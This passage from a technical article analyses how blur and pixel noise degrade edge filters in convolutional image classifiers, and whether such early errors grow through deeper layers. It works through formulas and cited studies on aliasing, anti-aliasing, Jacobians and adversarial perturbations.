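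The first layer may still detect edges despite its low score. Because of the ReLU, a filter that responds to an orange-to-blue edge outputs zero for a blue-to-orange one, so later layers have to combine several filters to cover all the edges at a given angle. Detecting a contour against a changing background depends on many first-layer filters.

### How much of an edge survives blur

The effect of blur on an edge filter has a simple formula if both are Gaussian. Take a step in brightness of height A, blurred with a Gaussian of width b. The filter is the derivative of a Gaussian of width a, which means that it smooths the image slightly and then measures the slope. Two Gaussian blurs in a row equal a single one of width

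s = √(a² + b²)

The slope of a step blurred by s is a bell curve centred on the edge, so the filter's response at distance x from the edge is

r(x) = A / (√(2π) · s) · exp(−x² / (2s²))

The peak is A / (√(2π) · s). For a sharp edge, b is zero and the peak is A / (√(2π) · a). Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the response that survives:

a / √(a² + b²)

The table applies this to four of the Gaussian blur levels from the first section.

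| Filter width a (pixels) | b = 1 (severity 1) | b = 2 (severity 2) | b = 4 (severity 4) | b = 6 (severity 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 45% | 24% | 16% |
| 2 | 89% | 71% | 45% | 32% |
| 4 | 97% | 89% | 71% | 55% |

Blur weakens the responses of fine filters most, and the first layer has only fine filters. A derivative-of-Gaussian filter needs a patch about six times as wide as its Gaussian width a, so a 7 × 7 filter can fit a width of about 1. A width of 4 needs roughly 25 pixels, which a network can cover only by stacking layers. Coarse edges can survive the blur, but the network has to detect them from weakened first-layer activations.

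Blur weakens the response to thin objects more than the table suggests, because the responses to their two edges have opposite signs and partly cancel when blur makes them overlap. For a pole two pixels wide, with a filter of width 1 and a blur of width 2, the peak response falls to 25% of its sharp value, compared with 45% for an isolated edge. The distance between the two peaks also grows from 2.4 to 4.6 pixels, so the pole appears fainter and almost twice as wide.

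Blur also makes the position of an edge less certain once there is any noise. The filter's response peaks at the edge, and noise shifts the peak. A sharp peak moves only slightly, but blur flattens the peak, and the same noise then moves it further. If the noise enters after the blur and has a standard deviation of σ per pixel, the typical position error in pixels is

√(3/8) · (σ/A) · (s/a)³

This approximation holds while the error is small compared with s. For a step of 40 grey levels (on a scale from 0 to 255) and mild noise of 5 grey levels, a filter of width 1 locates a sharp edge to within about 0.08 pixels. A blur of width 2 raises the error to 0.86 pixels. With a filter of width 4, the same blur raises the error only from 0.08 to 0.11 pixels.

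### Noise in the filter output

Convolution is linear, so the activation on a noisy image is the clean activation plus the filter's response to the noise alone. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the variances add up, and the random part of the activation has a standard deviation of

σ · √(Σ w²)

A filter's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For the Sobel filter, that sum is 12 and the norm is 3.46. A vertical step of 40 grey levels gives an activation of (1 + 2 + 1) · 40 = 160. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels, about the lowest level in ImageNet-C, adds a random part with a standard deviation of about 20 · 3.46 = 69. The response to the edge is 2.3 times as large. At the highest noise level, the random part would be about 336 if pixel values weren't clipped, which is about twice the response to the edge.

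Blur and noise together are worse for this filter than either alone. A blur of width 2 reduces the Sobel response to the same step from 160 to about 60, which is less than one standard deviation of the noise.

For the derivative-of-Gaussian filter, one formula covers both corruptions. If the filter also smooths along the edge with the same width a, the ratio of peak response to noise is

2 · (A/σ) · a² / √(a² + b²)

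With a brightness step of 40 and noise of 20, a filter of width 1 has a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 on a sharp edge and 1.8 on one blurred by 2 pixels. A filter of width 4 has ratios of 16 and 14. Wide filters average over more pixels, which cancels much of the noise, and blur lowers their ratio only slightly. However, they merge closely spaced details, such as the spokes of a wheel or the legs of a distant pedestrian.

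### What ReLU and max pooling do to the noise

Before the ReLU, the noise in a flat part of the image averages out to zero. The ReLU removes the negative half and keeps the positive half, so the average becomes positive:

mean activation = σ_y / √(2π)

where σ_y is the standard deviation of the noise in the activation. In the Sobel example that is 69 / 2.5, or about 28, if the filter has no bias (the constant that the network adds to each activation). The flat region now has a faint edge signal everywhere. The average response at the true edge stays close to 160.

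Max pooling strengthens this false signal because it keeps the highest activation in each window, which is likely to contain a large positive error. For Sobel activations on a flat region, 2 × 2 max pooling gives a mean of about 63, after accounting for the noise that neighbouring activations share because their pixels overlap. Average pooling would leave the mean at 28. ResNet-50 pools over 3 × 3 windows, which gives each window nine chances of a large error instead of four.

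With noisy input, max pooling misses fewer true edges but produces more false ones. Suppose a later layer counts any activation above 80, half the clean edge response, as an edge. Before pooling, noise pushes 12% of flat positions above 80 and 12% of true edge positions below it. After 2 × 2 max pooling, 34% of flat windows are above 80, but only 0.3% of windows that lie entirely on the edge fall below it.

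A negative bias can suppress much of the false signal. With a bias of −80, the average activation in the flat region drops from 28 to about 4, and the edge still gives about 84. But the same bias removes the edge that blur had weakened to 60. Training on clean images does not tune the bias for noise or blur, and no single value works well for both.

### How strided layers turn fine noise into coarse patterns

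After a layer with stride 2, the smaller map can represent patterns only up to 0.25 cycles per original pixel. Finer patterns appear in it as coarser ones, an effect called aliasing. Stripes with a frequency f between 0.25 and 0.5 appear with a frequency of 0.5 − f, so stripes that repeat every 2.2 original pixels (f = 0.45) become stripes that repeat every 20 original pixels, at full strength. This makes fine noise impossible to tell apart from coarse structure.

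Keeping every second pixel in both directions folds four parts of white noise's spectrum onto one, so each remaining frequency has four times the noise power. In an image whose power falls as 1/f², that halves the frequency above which noise is stronger than the image. Gaussian noise of severity 3 would then obscure everything above 0.10 cycles per pixel instead of 0.20. Without downsampling, it takes severity 5 to obscure that much. A real network applies learned filters before it discards activations, so how much detail it loses depends on how much high-frequency noise those filters let through.

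The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before downsampling. Blurring with weights of (1, 2, 1)/4 in each direction reduces the standard deviation of white noise to 38% of its original value. Horizontal stripes at f = 0.05 cycles per pixel keep 98% of their strength, while those at f = 0.45 keep only 2%.

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, applied this remedy to common classifiers. Max pooling takes the maximum at every position and then discards most of the results, and Zhang put a small blur between these two steps. His example is the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Ordinary pooling in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a shift of one pixel it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. With the blur, pooling gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75 at every position after it, so the two results are much closer together.

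Zhang trained ResNet-50 with the (1, 2, 1) blur on clean ImageNet images and tested it on ImageNet-C. Its average error fell from 71.3% to 66.4% on the three noise corruptions and from 65.0% to 63.1% on the four blurs. The error on clean images also fell, from 23.8% to 23.2%, so some of the gain on noise may not be due to robustness. But Zhang left the first strided convolution unchanged to save computation, so the layer closest to the pixel noise could still alias, and the experiment may understate what full anti-aliasing can do.

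Li, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Wavelet Integrated CNNs for Noise-Robust Image Classification*, used a wavelet transform instead. It splits a feature map into one low-frequency part and three high-frequency parts, each half as wide and half as high. Their networks pass on the low-frequency part and drop the rest. With the simplest wavelet, Haar, the low-frequency part is twice the average of each 2 × 2 block, so the change amounts to replacing max pooling with average pooling, and removing the stride from each strided convolution and averaging its output.

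They scored the networks by mean corruption error (mCE), which divides a classifier's error by that of the 2012 classifier AlexNet, so a score of 100 means it did as badly as AlexNet. In ResNet-18, their best wavelet for noise lowered the noise mCE from 88.97 to 80.38 and the blur mCE from 87.69 to 84.47. Accuracy on clean images rose from 69.8% to 71.6%, but the error score for JPEG compression also rose, from 85.5 to 88.6. The larger ResNets also improved on noise, but VGG-16 did not clearly improve.

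Li and colleagues attribute the gain to dropping the high-frequency parts, where most of the noise is, but at least some of the gain must come from something else. They also built a ResNet-18 that keeps all four parts, and it too beat the original ResNet-18 with every wavelet they tried. For three of the six wavelets, it even had a lower noise mCE than the version that drops the high frequencies, though that might be because it has almost twice as many parameters.

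The feature maps they show are more direct evidence. When they added Gaussian noise to a photograph of a porcelain bottle, the bottle vanished from a feature map of the ordinary ResNet-18, but its basic shape stayed visible in the wavelet version's map. They picked one channel and a few images, so the maps illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

*WaveCNet* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet detected small, medium and large objects in COCO more accurately with wavelet backbones. Detectors can therefore do without the detail these backbones discard. Because COCO consists of ordinary photographs, the results don't show that the detectors keep more of their accuracy under noise.

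Blurring before downsampling doesn't remove aliasing completely. Azulay and Weiss's *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that it made classifiers much less sensitive to small shifts on CIFAR-10, but helped far less on ImageNet. For unusual images, a one-pixel shift still had up to a 20% chance of changing the predicted class. Azulay and Weiss suspect that the non-linear steps cause this. A ReLU cuts off the lower half of a wave, and the resulting sharp corners contain new, higher frequencies. A wave at 0.3 cycles per position gains a component at 0.6, which appears at 0.4 because the grid cannot represent 0.6. This happens inside the layer, after any earlier blur. *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020) therefore puts its filters around the convolution and before the ReLU, while Zhang's filters come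 after the ReLU.

### Which frequencies disturb a network most

Yin and colleagues measured classifiers' sensitivity to each frequency by adding one striped pattern at a time to test images, always at the same strength, and recording the error rate. On CIFAR-10 the stripes changed pixel values by 0.125 (root mean square), and on ImageNet by 0.07, slightly less than the mildest Gaussian noise. Normally trained classifiers were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Some of the ImageNet patterns cut accuracy from 76% to below 30%, although people could still recognise the objects.

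They repeated the test inside the CIFAR-10 network, recording how much each pattern changed the output of the first convolution, of three later blocks and of the final scores. They published these results as colour maps without numerical values. For the first convolution, though, we can work out what the map must depend on. The layer is linear, so before any ReLU the change is the filter's response to the stripes, whatever the photograph shows. For the one-row edge filter (−1, 0, 1), stripes of frequency f change the activation in proportion to

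2 · |sin(2πf)|

The filter's gain is 0.62 at f = 0.05 and 2 at f = 0.25, so stripes that repeat every four pixels produce about three times as much output as equally strong stripes that repeat every 20. Under the 1/f² law, however, photographs have only about a fifth as much contrast at f = 0.25 as at f = 0.05. A linear filter cannot change the ratio of noise to image at any one frequency, but an edge filter gives more weight to the frequencies where that ratio is highest.

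If fine patterns cause much of the trouble, removing them before the first layer should help. Yin and colleagues trained classifiers with a fixed filter before the first layer that passed only low frequencies or only high ones. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities of each corruption.

| Test images | No filter | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
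|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 89.3 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, glass blur | 56.8 | 87.7 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-10, shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
| CIFAR-10, impulse noise | 54.3 | 60.0 | 36.2 |
| ImageNet, clean | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| ImageNet, defocus blur | 50.2 | 58.0 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 49.0 | 39.8 |

The low-frequency classifier had to learn from coarse edges, which blur leaves behind, so its large gain on blur fits the edge formula. Its gain on noise is smaller. The CIFAR-10 filter removes 78% of the power of white noise, but the rest lies at the low frequencies the classifier depends on. The filter also lowers accuracy on clean images by four to five points. On ImageNet images with fog, which mostly affects low frequencies, it lowers accuracy from 57% to 40%.

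*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) proposes a softer version of the same idea, which penalises the first few layers during training instead of filtering every image. The penalty applies when their activations change after high frequencies are removed from their input.

### Building better edge detectors

Another approach is to redesign the first layer so that it detects edges more reliably. Le and Kayal proposed an edge-detecting neuron with the activation

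o = Σ α_c · |w · (p_c − mean of p_c)| + b

Here p_c is the image patch in colour channel c, w is the set of weights that all three channels share, and α_c is a positive weight for each channel. Subtracting the mean removes overall brightness, and taking the absolute value treats dark-to-light and light-to-dark edges the same. Le and Kayal trained a single neuron to separate randomly coloured diagonal edges from noise patches. After 1,000 training steps, an ordinary neuron had 50% accuracy, no better than chance, while the edge-detecting neuron had 99.9%. An ordinary network with three filters in a hidden layer also reached 99.9%.

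They then replaced the first layer of two classifiers with these neurons. A VGG network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.8% to 77.5% on normal images, but rose from 32.7% to 76.3% on photographic negatives and from 61.4% to 73.2% on images with shifted colours. A ResNet's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, fell from 52.4% to 44.1% on normal images and rose from 11.6% to 42.5% on negatives. So a more consistent edge signal in the first layer can make the network more robust, at least against colour changes.

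Those tests don't include blur or pixel noise, and there is reason to doubt the design would help with noise. Suppose all three colour channels have independent noise of 20 grey levels. In an ordinary filter that averages the Sobel response over the channels, positive and negative errors partly cancel before the ReLU, so the mean activation on a flat region is 16. The edge-detecting neuron takes the absolute value in each channel first, so the errors don't cancel and its mean activation is 55. Both give 160 for a clean grey step of 40. A suitable bias could subtract most of the 55, but the right bias would again depend on the noise level.

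Later designs combine edge filters with smoothing. *LEGNet* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a backbone for detecting objects in aerial and satellite images, which are often blurred or noisy. Its first layers use fixed filters that smooth the image and pick out rapid changes in brightness. The next stage adds fixed Scharr filters, a variant of Sobel that responds more evenly to edges at different angles. By the norm formula, a Scharr filter's signal-to-noise ratio is about 10% lower than Sobel's, so smoothing first makes sense. Later stages contain only Gaussian smoothing, because Lu and colleagues found that adding edge features to deeper layers reduced accuracy and made training unstable.

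With a two-stage detector, LEGNet reached a mean AP of 80.0% on DOTA, a standard collection of aerial images, ahead of the earlier backbones in the comparison. But DOTA mixes good and poor images, so we can't tell from the score how much of the improvement came from handling blur or noise.

*Deep Edge Filter* (2025) keeps the high-frequency part of a network's internal feature maps, nearly the opposite of what Li and colleagues' wavelet networks do. Yet on corrupted CIFAR-10 images it raised a classifier's average accuracy from 21% to 42% on the three noise corruptions and from 49% to 59% on the four blurs. One possible reason is the ReLU effect described above. Pixel noise leaves a fairly even positive signal across flat regions, and removing the low-frequency part of a feature map would subtract it. High frequencies in a feature map are not the same as high frequencies in the image, and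 the two results can both be right.

### How contours break

Blur breaks a contour where the object has little contrast with its background. With the cutoff of 80 used earlier, the smallest step the Sobel filter detects rises from 20 grey levels at a sharp edge to 54 after a blur of width 2. A grey car might differ from the bright sky by 80 levels and from the road by 40. In the blurred image, its roof line gives an activation of about 119, which is above the cutoff, but its lower outline gives only 60 and is lost. The gap appears in the same place in every feature map that depends on this filter, and averaging along the edge cannot close it.

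Noise makes gaps in an edge at random places. On the 40-level edge with noise of 20, the activation at each position has a 12% chance of falling below the cutoff. Sobel activations three rows apart share no pixels, so a vertical edge 60 pixels long contains 20 independent measurements. The chance that all 20 are above the cutoff is 7%, and on average two or three fall below it. A later filter that averages along the edge can bridge these gaps because the activations on either side are still strong.

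The same noise also creates short false contours in flat regions, where blur adds nothing. A later filter that needs three independent edge responses in a line would fire by chance at about 0.2% of positions in such a region, or about 76 places on a blank wall of 200 by 200 pixels. At noise severity 3, the number rises to about 1,200.

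## Do early errors grow as they pass through deeper layers?

Blur and noise disturb the first layer. The usual answer to whether the damage then grows in deeper layers goes back to an experiment on image classifiers. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) tested four convolutional networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class. They applied Gaussian blur with a width of 1 to 9 pixels and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 100 grey levels. All four networks lost accuracy quickly under both. At a noise level of 90, average accuracy was below 20%, although Dodge and Karam considered the pictures still easy for a person to recognise.

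To find out why blur and noise cause errors, Dodge and Karam looked inside VGG-16, one of the four networks they tested, while it processed a photograph of a Persian cat. The network labelled the original correctly, but called it a toy poodle after a blur of width 2 and a chow-chow after mild noise. They compared the feature maps from the first and last of its 13 convolutional layers. Blur changed the first-layer maps only slightly but the last-layer maps a lot, and they concluded that "small changes in the first layer response are propagating to create larger changes". Noise was already obvious in the first layer. The last-layer maps looked less noisy, but still differed greatly from the original's.

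### What one cat can show

The cat example shows that the last layer of VGG-16 can change a lot even when the first-layer maps look nearly the same. It doesn't show how often this happens, or where in the eleven layers between them the change arises.

The picture is also a biased choice, because the network misclassified it under both distortions. The noise that made the network label the cat a chow-chow had a standard deviation of only 7 grey levels, about a third of the mildest level in ImageNet-C. The undistorted picture was probably already close to the boundary with another class. A picture that kept its label might have shown a smaller change in the last layer.

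Inspecting the feature maps by eye also makes the change in late layers look larger. A first-layer map in VGG-16 has 224 × 224 positions, so the map of a blurred cat photo still looks like the same cat with softer lines. A last-layer map has only 14 × 14 positions, so it looks like a different pattern if a handful of them change.

The accuracy results don't fit the idea that errors grow with depth especially well either. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet have many more layers than the other two networks, yet they lost accuracy more slowly under noise. If every extra layer made errors larger, we would expect them to lose accuracy faster. This is weak evidence, since the four networks also differ in filter size and in accuracy on clean images.

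### Relative feature error and layer gain

To replace the visual comparison with a number, write h_l(x) for all the activations of layer l on the clean image x, and h_l(x′) for those on the corrupted image x′. The relative feature error is

e_l = ‖h_l(x′) − h_l(x)‖ / ‖h_l(x)‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. The gain of layer l is the factor by which it changes this error:

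g_l = e_l / e_(l−1)

The error after L layers is then the error in the pixels times all the gains:

e_L = e_0 · g_1 · g_2 · … · g_L

Small differences in gain per layer compound with depth. Ten layers with a gain of 1.2 multiply an error by 6.2, while ten layers with a gain of 0.9 multiply it by 0.35. An error of 0.05 would grow to 0.31 in the first network and shrink to 0.017 in the second.

The relative error can't grow without limit. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so if the clean and corrupted activations have the same length, the relative error is at most √2, or about 1.41. It reaches that value when the two images activate entirely different filters or positions.

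We can use this measure to check whether the first-layer error is really small. The table uses the ideal 1/f² image from the first section, with its mean brightness subtracted, and the one-row edge filter (−1, 0, 1).

| Corruption at severity 2 | Relative error in the pixels | Relative error in the edge map, before ReLU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.12 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.7 |
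| Gaussian blur, s = 2 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 1.7 |

Blur as wide as Dodge and Karam used on the cat therefore removes most of a fine edge filter's output, even if the map still looks familiar. The COCO measurements showed that blur causes less pixel error on real photographs. The error also depends on the filter, and one that averages nine pixels would reduce the noise error from 0.60 to a little over 0.2. But in the edge channels, the error is close to its maximum after a single layer, so deeper layers can't increase it much.

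The first layer's gain also depends on whether the image's mean brightness of 0.5 counts as part of the signal. If it does, the same noise produces an error of only 0.22 in the pixels, and the edge filter's gain becomes 4.5. This is because the filter discards the mean, which made up most of the image vector's length.

### The error as a product of Jacobians

For small errors, calculus gives the gain of each layer. The Jacobian J_l of a layer is a table that lists how much each of its outputs changes per unit change in each of its inputs. If δ_0 is the error in the pixels, the error after L layers is approximately

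δ_L ≈ J_L · J_(L−1) · … · J_1 · δ_0

For a convolution followed by a ReLU, the Jacobian is the matrix of filter weights, with zeros in the rows where the ReLU is off. A residual block adds its input to the output of its layers, so its Jacobian is I + R, where the identity matrix I copies the error unchanged and R is the Jacobian of those layers.

A layer's Jacobian stretches errors by different amounts in different directions. Its singular values are the stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest singular value is the most the layer can stretch any error, so multiplying together each layer's largest singular value gives an upper limit on the growth of δ.

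Such limits can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, with one singular value of 3 and 99 of 0.5. An error along the strongest direction triples. A random error spreads evenly over all 100 directions, and the layer multiplies its root mean square length by

√((3² + 99 · 0.5²) / 100) = 0.58

Across ten of these layers, an error can grow by a factor of at most 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If each layer's strong direction is unrelated to the ones before it, a random error shrinks to about 0.4% of its original length. If every layer maps its strong direction onto the strong direction of the next, the same error grows about 5,900 times, because the small part of it that lies in that direction triples at each layer. Whether errors grow therefore depends on how the layers line up with one another and with the error, as well as on the singular values of each layer.

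In *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023) measured the gain from pixels to class scores in two convolutional classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-19. For each of 16,500 ImageNet photographs, they made an adversarial perturbation with DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and a random perturbation of the same length.

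| Network | Mean gain, DeepFool | Mean gain, random |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 102 | below 2 |
| VGG-19 | 117 | about 3 |

If these total gains are spread evenly over VGG-19's 19 weight layers, each layer multiplies the adversarial perturbations by 1.29 and the random ones by 1.06. The network can therefore amplify some errors greatly, but it amplifies errors in random directions very little. A typical DeepFool perturbation was only about a thousandth of the length of the image vector, though. Noise at severity 1 of ImageNet-C is roughly 150 times stronger, so we can't assume that the network would also amplify it by a factor of 3.

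Another misleading summary of a Jacobian is its determinant, the product of all its singular values. Lagzi (2018), in *Residual networks classify inputs based on their neural transient dynamics*, studied a fully connected residual network with 15 layers of 1,064 neurons, trained on handwritten digits. The determinant for errors starting at layer 4 was orders of magnitude larger than for errors starting at layer 10, and Lagzi concluded that early errors are greatly amplified. But with 1,064 directions, stretching each by just 1% multiplies the determinant by about 40,000. The determinants could therefore differ this much even if every error grew very little.

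### Three ways for an error to "grow"

People who say that errors grow through a network may mean that the error gets larger in absolute size, that it gets larger relative to the signal, or that it turns towards directions that change the output. Any one of these can happen without the others.

The 100-dimensional layer described earlier shrinks a random error to 0.58 of its length. If the clean signal lies along the strong direction, the layer triples it, and the relative error falls to 0.19 of its previous value. If the signal lies in the weak directions, the layer halves it, and the relative error rises to 1.16 times its previous value, even though the error itself has shrunk.

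Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, derived the general formula. For a layer with matrix M and n inputs, random noise has a relative gain g given by

g² = ‖M‖_F² · ‖x‖² / (n · ‖Mx‖²)

Here x is the clean input to the layer and ‖M‖_F² is the sum of the squared singular values, 33.75 in the example. (Arora and colleagues define the noise slightly differently, and their version has no n.) A layer suppresses noise well if it stretches its usual inputs much more than it stretches an average direction.

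The effect of an error also depends on its direction. Suppose the class scores at the end of a network are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox. Adding 2 to all three is a relative error of 0.59, but it leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Lowering the cat score by 1.1 and raising the dog score by 1.1 is a relative error of only 0.26, but it changes the prediction from cat to dog.

The same applies in earlier layers, where the number of directions is much higher. To first order, an error δ in some layer changes the gap between two class scores by

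change in gap ≈ v · δ

where v holds the derivatives of the gap with respect to each activation. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14 × 14 × 512 activations, about 100,000. A random error in that many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to v. An error that points straight along v changes the gap about 317 times as much as a random error of the same length typically does, since 317 is the square root of the number of activations.

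### Absolute size

*Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (Rothauge, Hu and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest measurement of how errors grow in size. The experiments used convolutional classifiers with 56 and 110 layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Each classifier has three stages, and each stage is a chain of residual units at one resolution.

Rothauge and colleagues first computed the singular values of the units. In a typical unit, a large share of them equalled 1, as expected if the unit copies its input and changes only some directions. A smaller number were above 1, so errors in those directions grow. The values hardly varied from one image to another. When the researchers multiplied the units of a stage together, the values near 1 disappeared and a few became very large. Units that each amplify errors only mildly can therefore combine into a stage that strongly amplifies errors in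 a few directions.

They then followed real perturbations through the 110-layer network for ten test images. Some were adversarial, made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. The others were random and had the same total size as the adversarial ones.

In the first two stages, random and adversarial perturbations both mostly grew, and the adversarial ones grew faster. In the third stage, the random perturbations shrank, but the adversarial ones grew sharply near the end, even though fewer singular values were above 1 in this stage than in earlier ones. The adversarial perturbations grew because, by the last unit, they had lined up closely with the direction that this unit stretches most, while the random ones had not.

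So early errors do grow through much of this network, as the usual explanation requires, but errors from random noise start to shrink before the output. Rothauge and colleagues adjusted for the number of positions in the maps, which changes between stages, but apparently not for the strength of the clean activations. Their curves show the absolute size of the errors, so an error that shrinks could still make up a larger share of the signal if the signal shrinks faster.

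### Size relative to the signal

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, did divide by the clean signal, and used the Gaussian noise from the standard corruption benchmark. (This is a different Zhang from the one who put blur into pooling layers.) Their VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10, correctly classified 91.1% of clean images, 82.7% at noise severity 1 and 39.9% at severity 5.

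Under noise, the relative error peaked at the third convolutional layer, dropped suddenly, and then rose again through the rest of the network. Zhang and colleagues interpreted the early peak as a sign that low-level feature detectors are sensitive to high-frequency noise, which fits the large error calculated above for an edge filter. They also made adversarial images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small steps like the one in FGSM. For these images, the relative error rose layer by layer without the early peak.

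In their tables for the adversarial case, the relative error under the weakest attack rose from 0.47 in the tenth convolutional layer to 1.08 in the thirteenth, a factor of 2.3. Under an attack eight times as strong, it rose from 1.18 to 1.88, a factor of 1.6. The error grew by a smaller factor when it was already large, as we would expect given the ceiling on the relative error.

The late rise under noise is harder to interpret because of how they averaged. They took the ratio of error to clean signal in each channel, then averaged the ratios over only the most sensitive channels of each layer. Suppose one channel has a clean signal of 10 and another has 0.1, and both have an error of 1. The average of the two ratios is 5.05, but the total error is about 20% of the total signal. Channels with almost no clean signal can dominate this kind of average, especially after a ReLU. In the adversarial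 tables, at twice the strength of the weakest attack, the ratio is 0.72 in the tenth convolution, 4.48 after its ReLU, and 0.91 in the next convolution. The network probably did not multiply the error by six and then remove most of it one step later.

Arora and colleagues got a more favourable result for a very similar network, a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer at a time, with the noise's norm set to 10% of the clean input's, and measured the relative error in all the layers above. The error faded rapidly as it moved up the network.

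Training seems to be responsible, because a network that has learned real visual patterns amplifies them more than noise. Arora and colleagues compared how strongly each layer responds to its real inputs with how strongly it could respond, a measure they call the layer cushion. By the formula above, a larger cushion means less sensitivity to noise. Training made the cushions much larger than they were with random weights, most of all from the eighth layer up. They also trained two AlexNets on the same images, one with correct labels and one with shuffled labels. The one with correct labels had larger cushions in the layer they plotted.

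Both results can be right, because the noise was different. Arora and colleagues injected fresh, patternless noise. Pixel noise first passes through the early filters and ReLUs, which give it a positive average across flat regions, as the previous section explained. Later layers can't average this offset away because it has the same sign at every position. Their result is good evidence that deep layers suppress patternless noise, but it probably overestimates how well those layers suppress pixel noise that earlier layers have altered.

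### Errors that turn towards the output

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) coined the term "error amplification effect" in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, a paper on cleaning up adversarial images before they reach a classifier. Their first denoiser was trained to match the original pixels as closely as possible. On the strongest attacks in its training set, it reduced the average pixel difference from 0.044 to 0.016, but the accuracy of the classifier, Inception v3, fell from 14.4% to 13.8%.

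The denoiser left a small error in the image, and the relative error, averaged over 30 images, grew steadily from layer to layer. In the top layer, it was nearly as large as the error from the untreated adversarial image and much larger than the error from Gaussian noise.

The second denoiser learned to match the classifier's final scores instead of the pixels. Accuracy on the same attacks rose to 69.2%, and the error in the top layer dropped almost to the level that Gaussian noise produces. Yet the cleaned images differed more from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial images had. In this case, the size of the late error depended mainly on whether the early error pointed in a direction that the later layers amplify, and hardly at all on how large the early error was.

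Adversarial perturbations show that small errors in early layers can grow into large ones in later layers, but an algorithm selected those perturbations because they have this effect. In the same experiments, the curves for Gaussian noise ended far lower. Citing the error amplification effect to explain why noise or blur hurts a network therefore applies a result about attacks to a different kind of corruption.

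However, adversarial and ordinary errors are related in that training on adversarial images reduced both. Zhang and colleagues trained a VGG-16 this way, and its relative errors were smaller than the ordinary network's under both attacks and Gaussian noise. Its accuracy at noise severity 5 was 79.5%, twice that of the ordinary network, but its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 85.1% instead of 91.1%. Most of the difference in error arose before the last few layers. Under the weakest attack, the relative error in the tenth convolution was 0.06, compared with 0.47 in the ordinary network. Over the next three layers it grew by a factor of 1.8, not much less than the ordinary network's 2.3.

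### Does adding layers make it worse?

If each layer amplifies errors, deeper networks should be more fragile. Tarawneh (2026) tested this in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* by training networks of different depths. To find out how coarsely a network can round its numbers before it fails, Tarawneh added noise to every weight matrix and hidden activation, in proportion to its usual size, but not to the image.

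Tarawneh's amplification G is the relative change in the output divided by the relative size of the noise, for very small noise. It counts only changes that affect the predicted probabilities, so adding the same amount to every class score has no effect. Of all the measurements here, it comes closest to testing whether errors turn towards directions that matter. Across depths D, the results roughly follow a power law, G ∝ D^ρ:

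| Trained network | ρ | Change in G when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional | −0.03 | −2% |
| Residual convolutional, with normalisation before each block | −0.03 | −2% |
| Residual convolutional, no scaling or normalisation | +0.09 | +6% |
| Plain convolutional, started from filters that copy their input | +0.16 | +12% |
| Plain fully connected | +0.55 | +46% |
| Standard vision transformer | −0.06 | −4% |

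To see what these numbers mean, consider a plain network in which each layer adds the same amount of independent noise. If every layer passes on earlier noise with a gain of 1, the variances add up and G grows with the square root of depth, or 41% per doubling. If every layer has a gain of 1.2, then

G² ∝ 1 + 1.2² + 1.2⁴ + … + 1.2^(2(D−1))

and going from 8 to 16 layers would multiply G by 4.4. The fully connected networks are close to the square-root rule. The standard convolutional classifiers are nowhere near either prediction, and the average contribution of each layer must shrink as the network gets deeper. Tarawneh describes this as mild attenuation, and finds that it appears during training.

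This is strong evidence that depth by itself does not make convolutional networks amplify noise. It is less informative about real images. The convolutional networks were small, with 64 channels per layer, and classified CIFAR-10 images. Each depth was a separately trained network, so the results don't show how a single error changes from layer to layer. Noise added independently at every layer also lacks the structure that pixel noise picks up as it passes through the layers.

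### Where the linear approximation fails

All the formulas with Jacobians assume that a small error doesn't switch any ReLU on or off. Arora and colleagues point out that a switch happens only where the noise has the opposite sign to the clean input of the ReLU and is larger. If the inputs and the noise both follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the noise has r times the standard deviation of the inputs, the share of ReLUs that switch is

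arctan(r) / π

A Jacobian computed on the clean image is wrong for 3% of its rows when the noise is 10% as strong as the signal, and for 25% when the two are equally strong, as they already are in the edge filter's output at severity 2.

With a bias of −80, the ReLU of the Sobel filter from the previous section is off everywhere in a flat region, so the Jacobian there is zero and the linear approximation predicts no error. But noise of 20 grey levels pushes some positions above zero and produces an error with a root mean square of about 16, which is about a fifth of the clean response of 80 at the edge.

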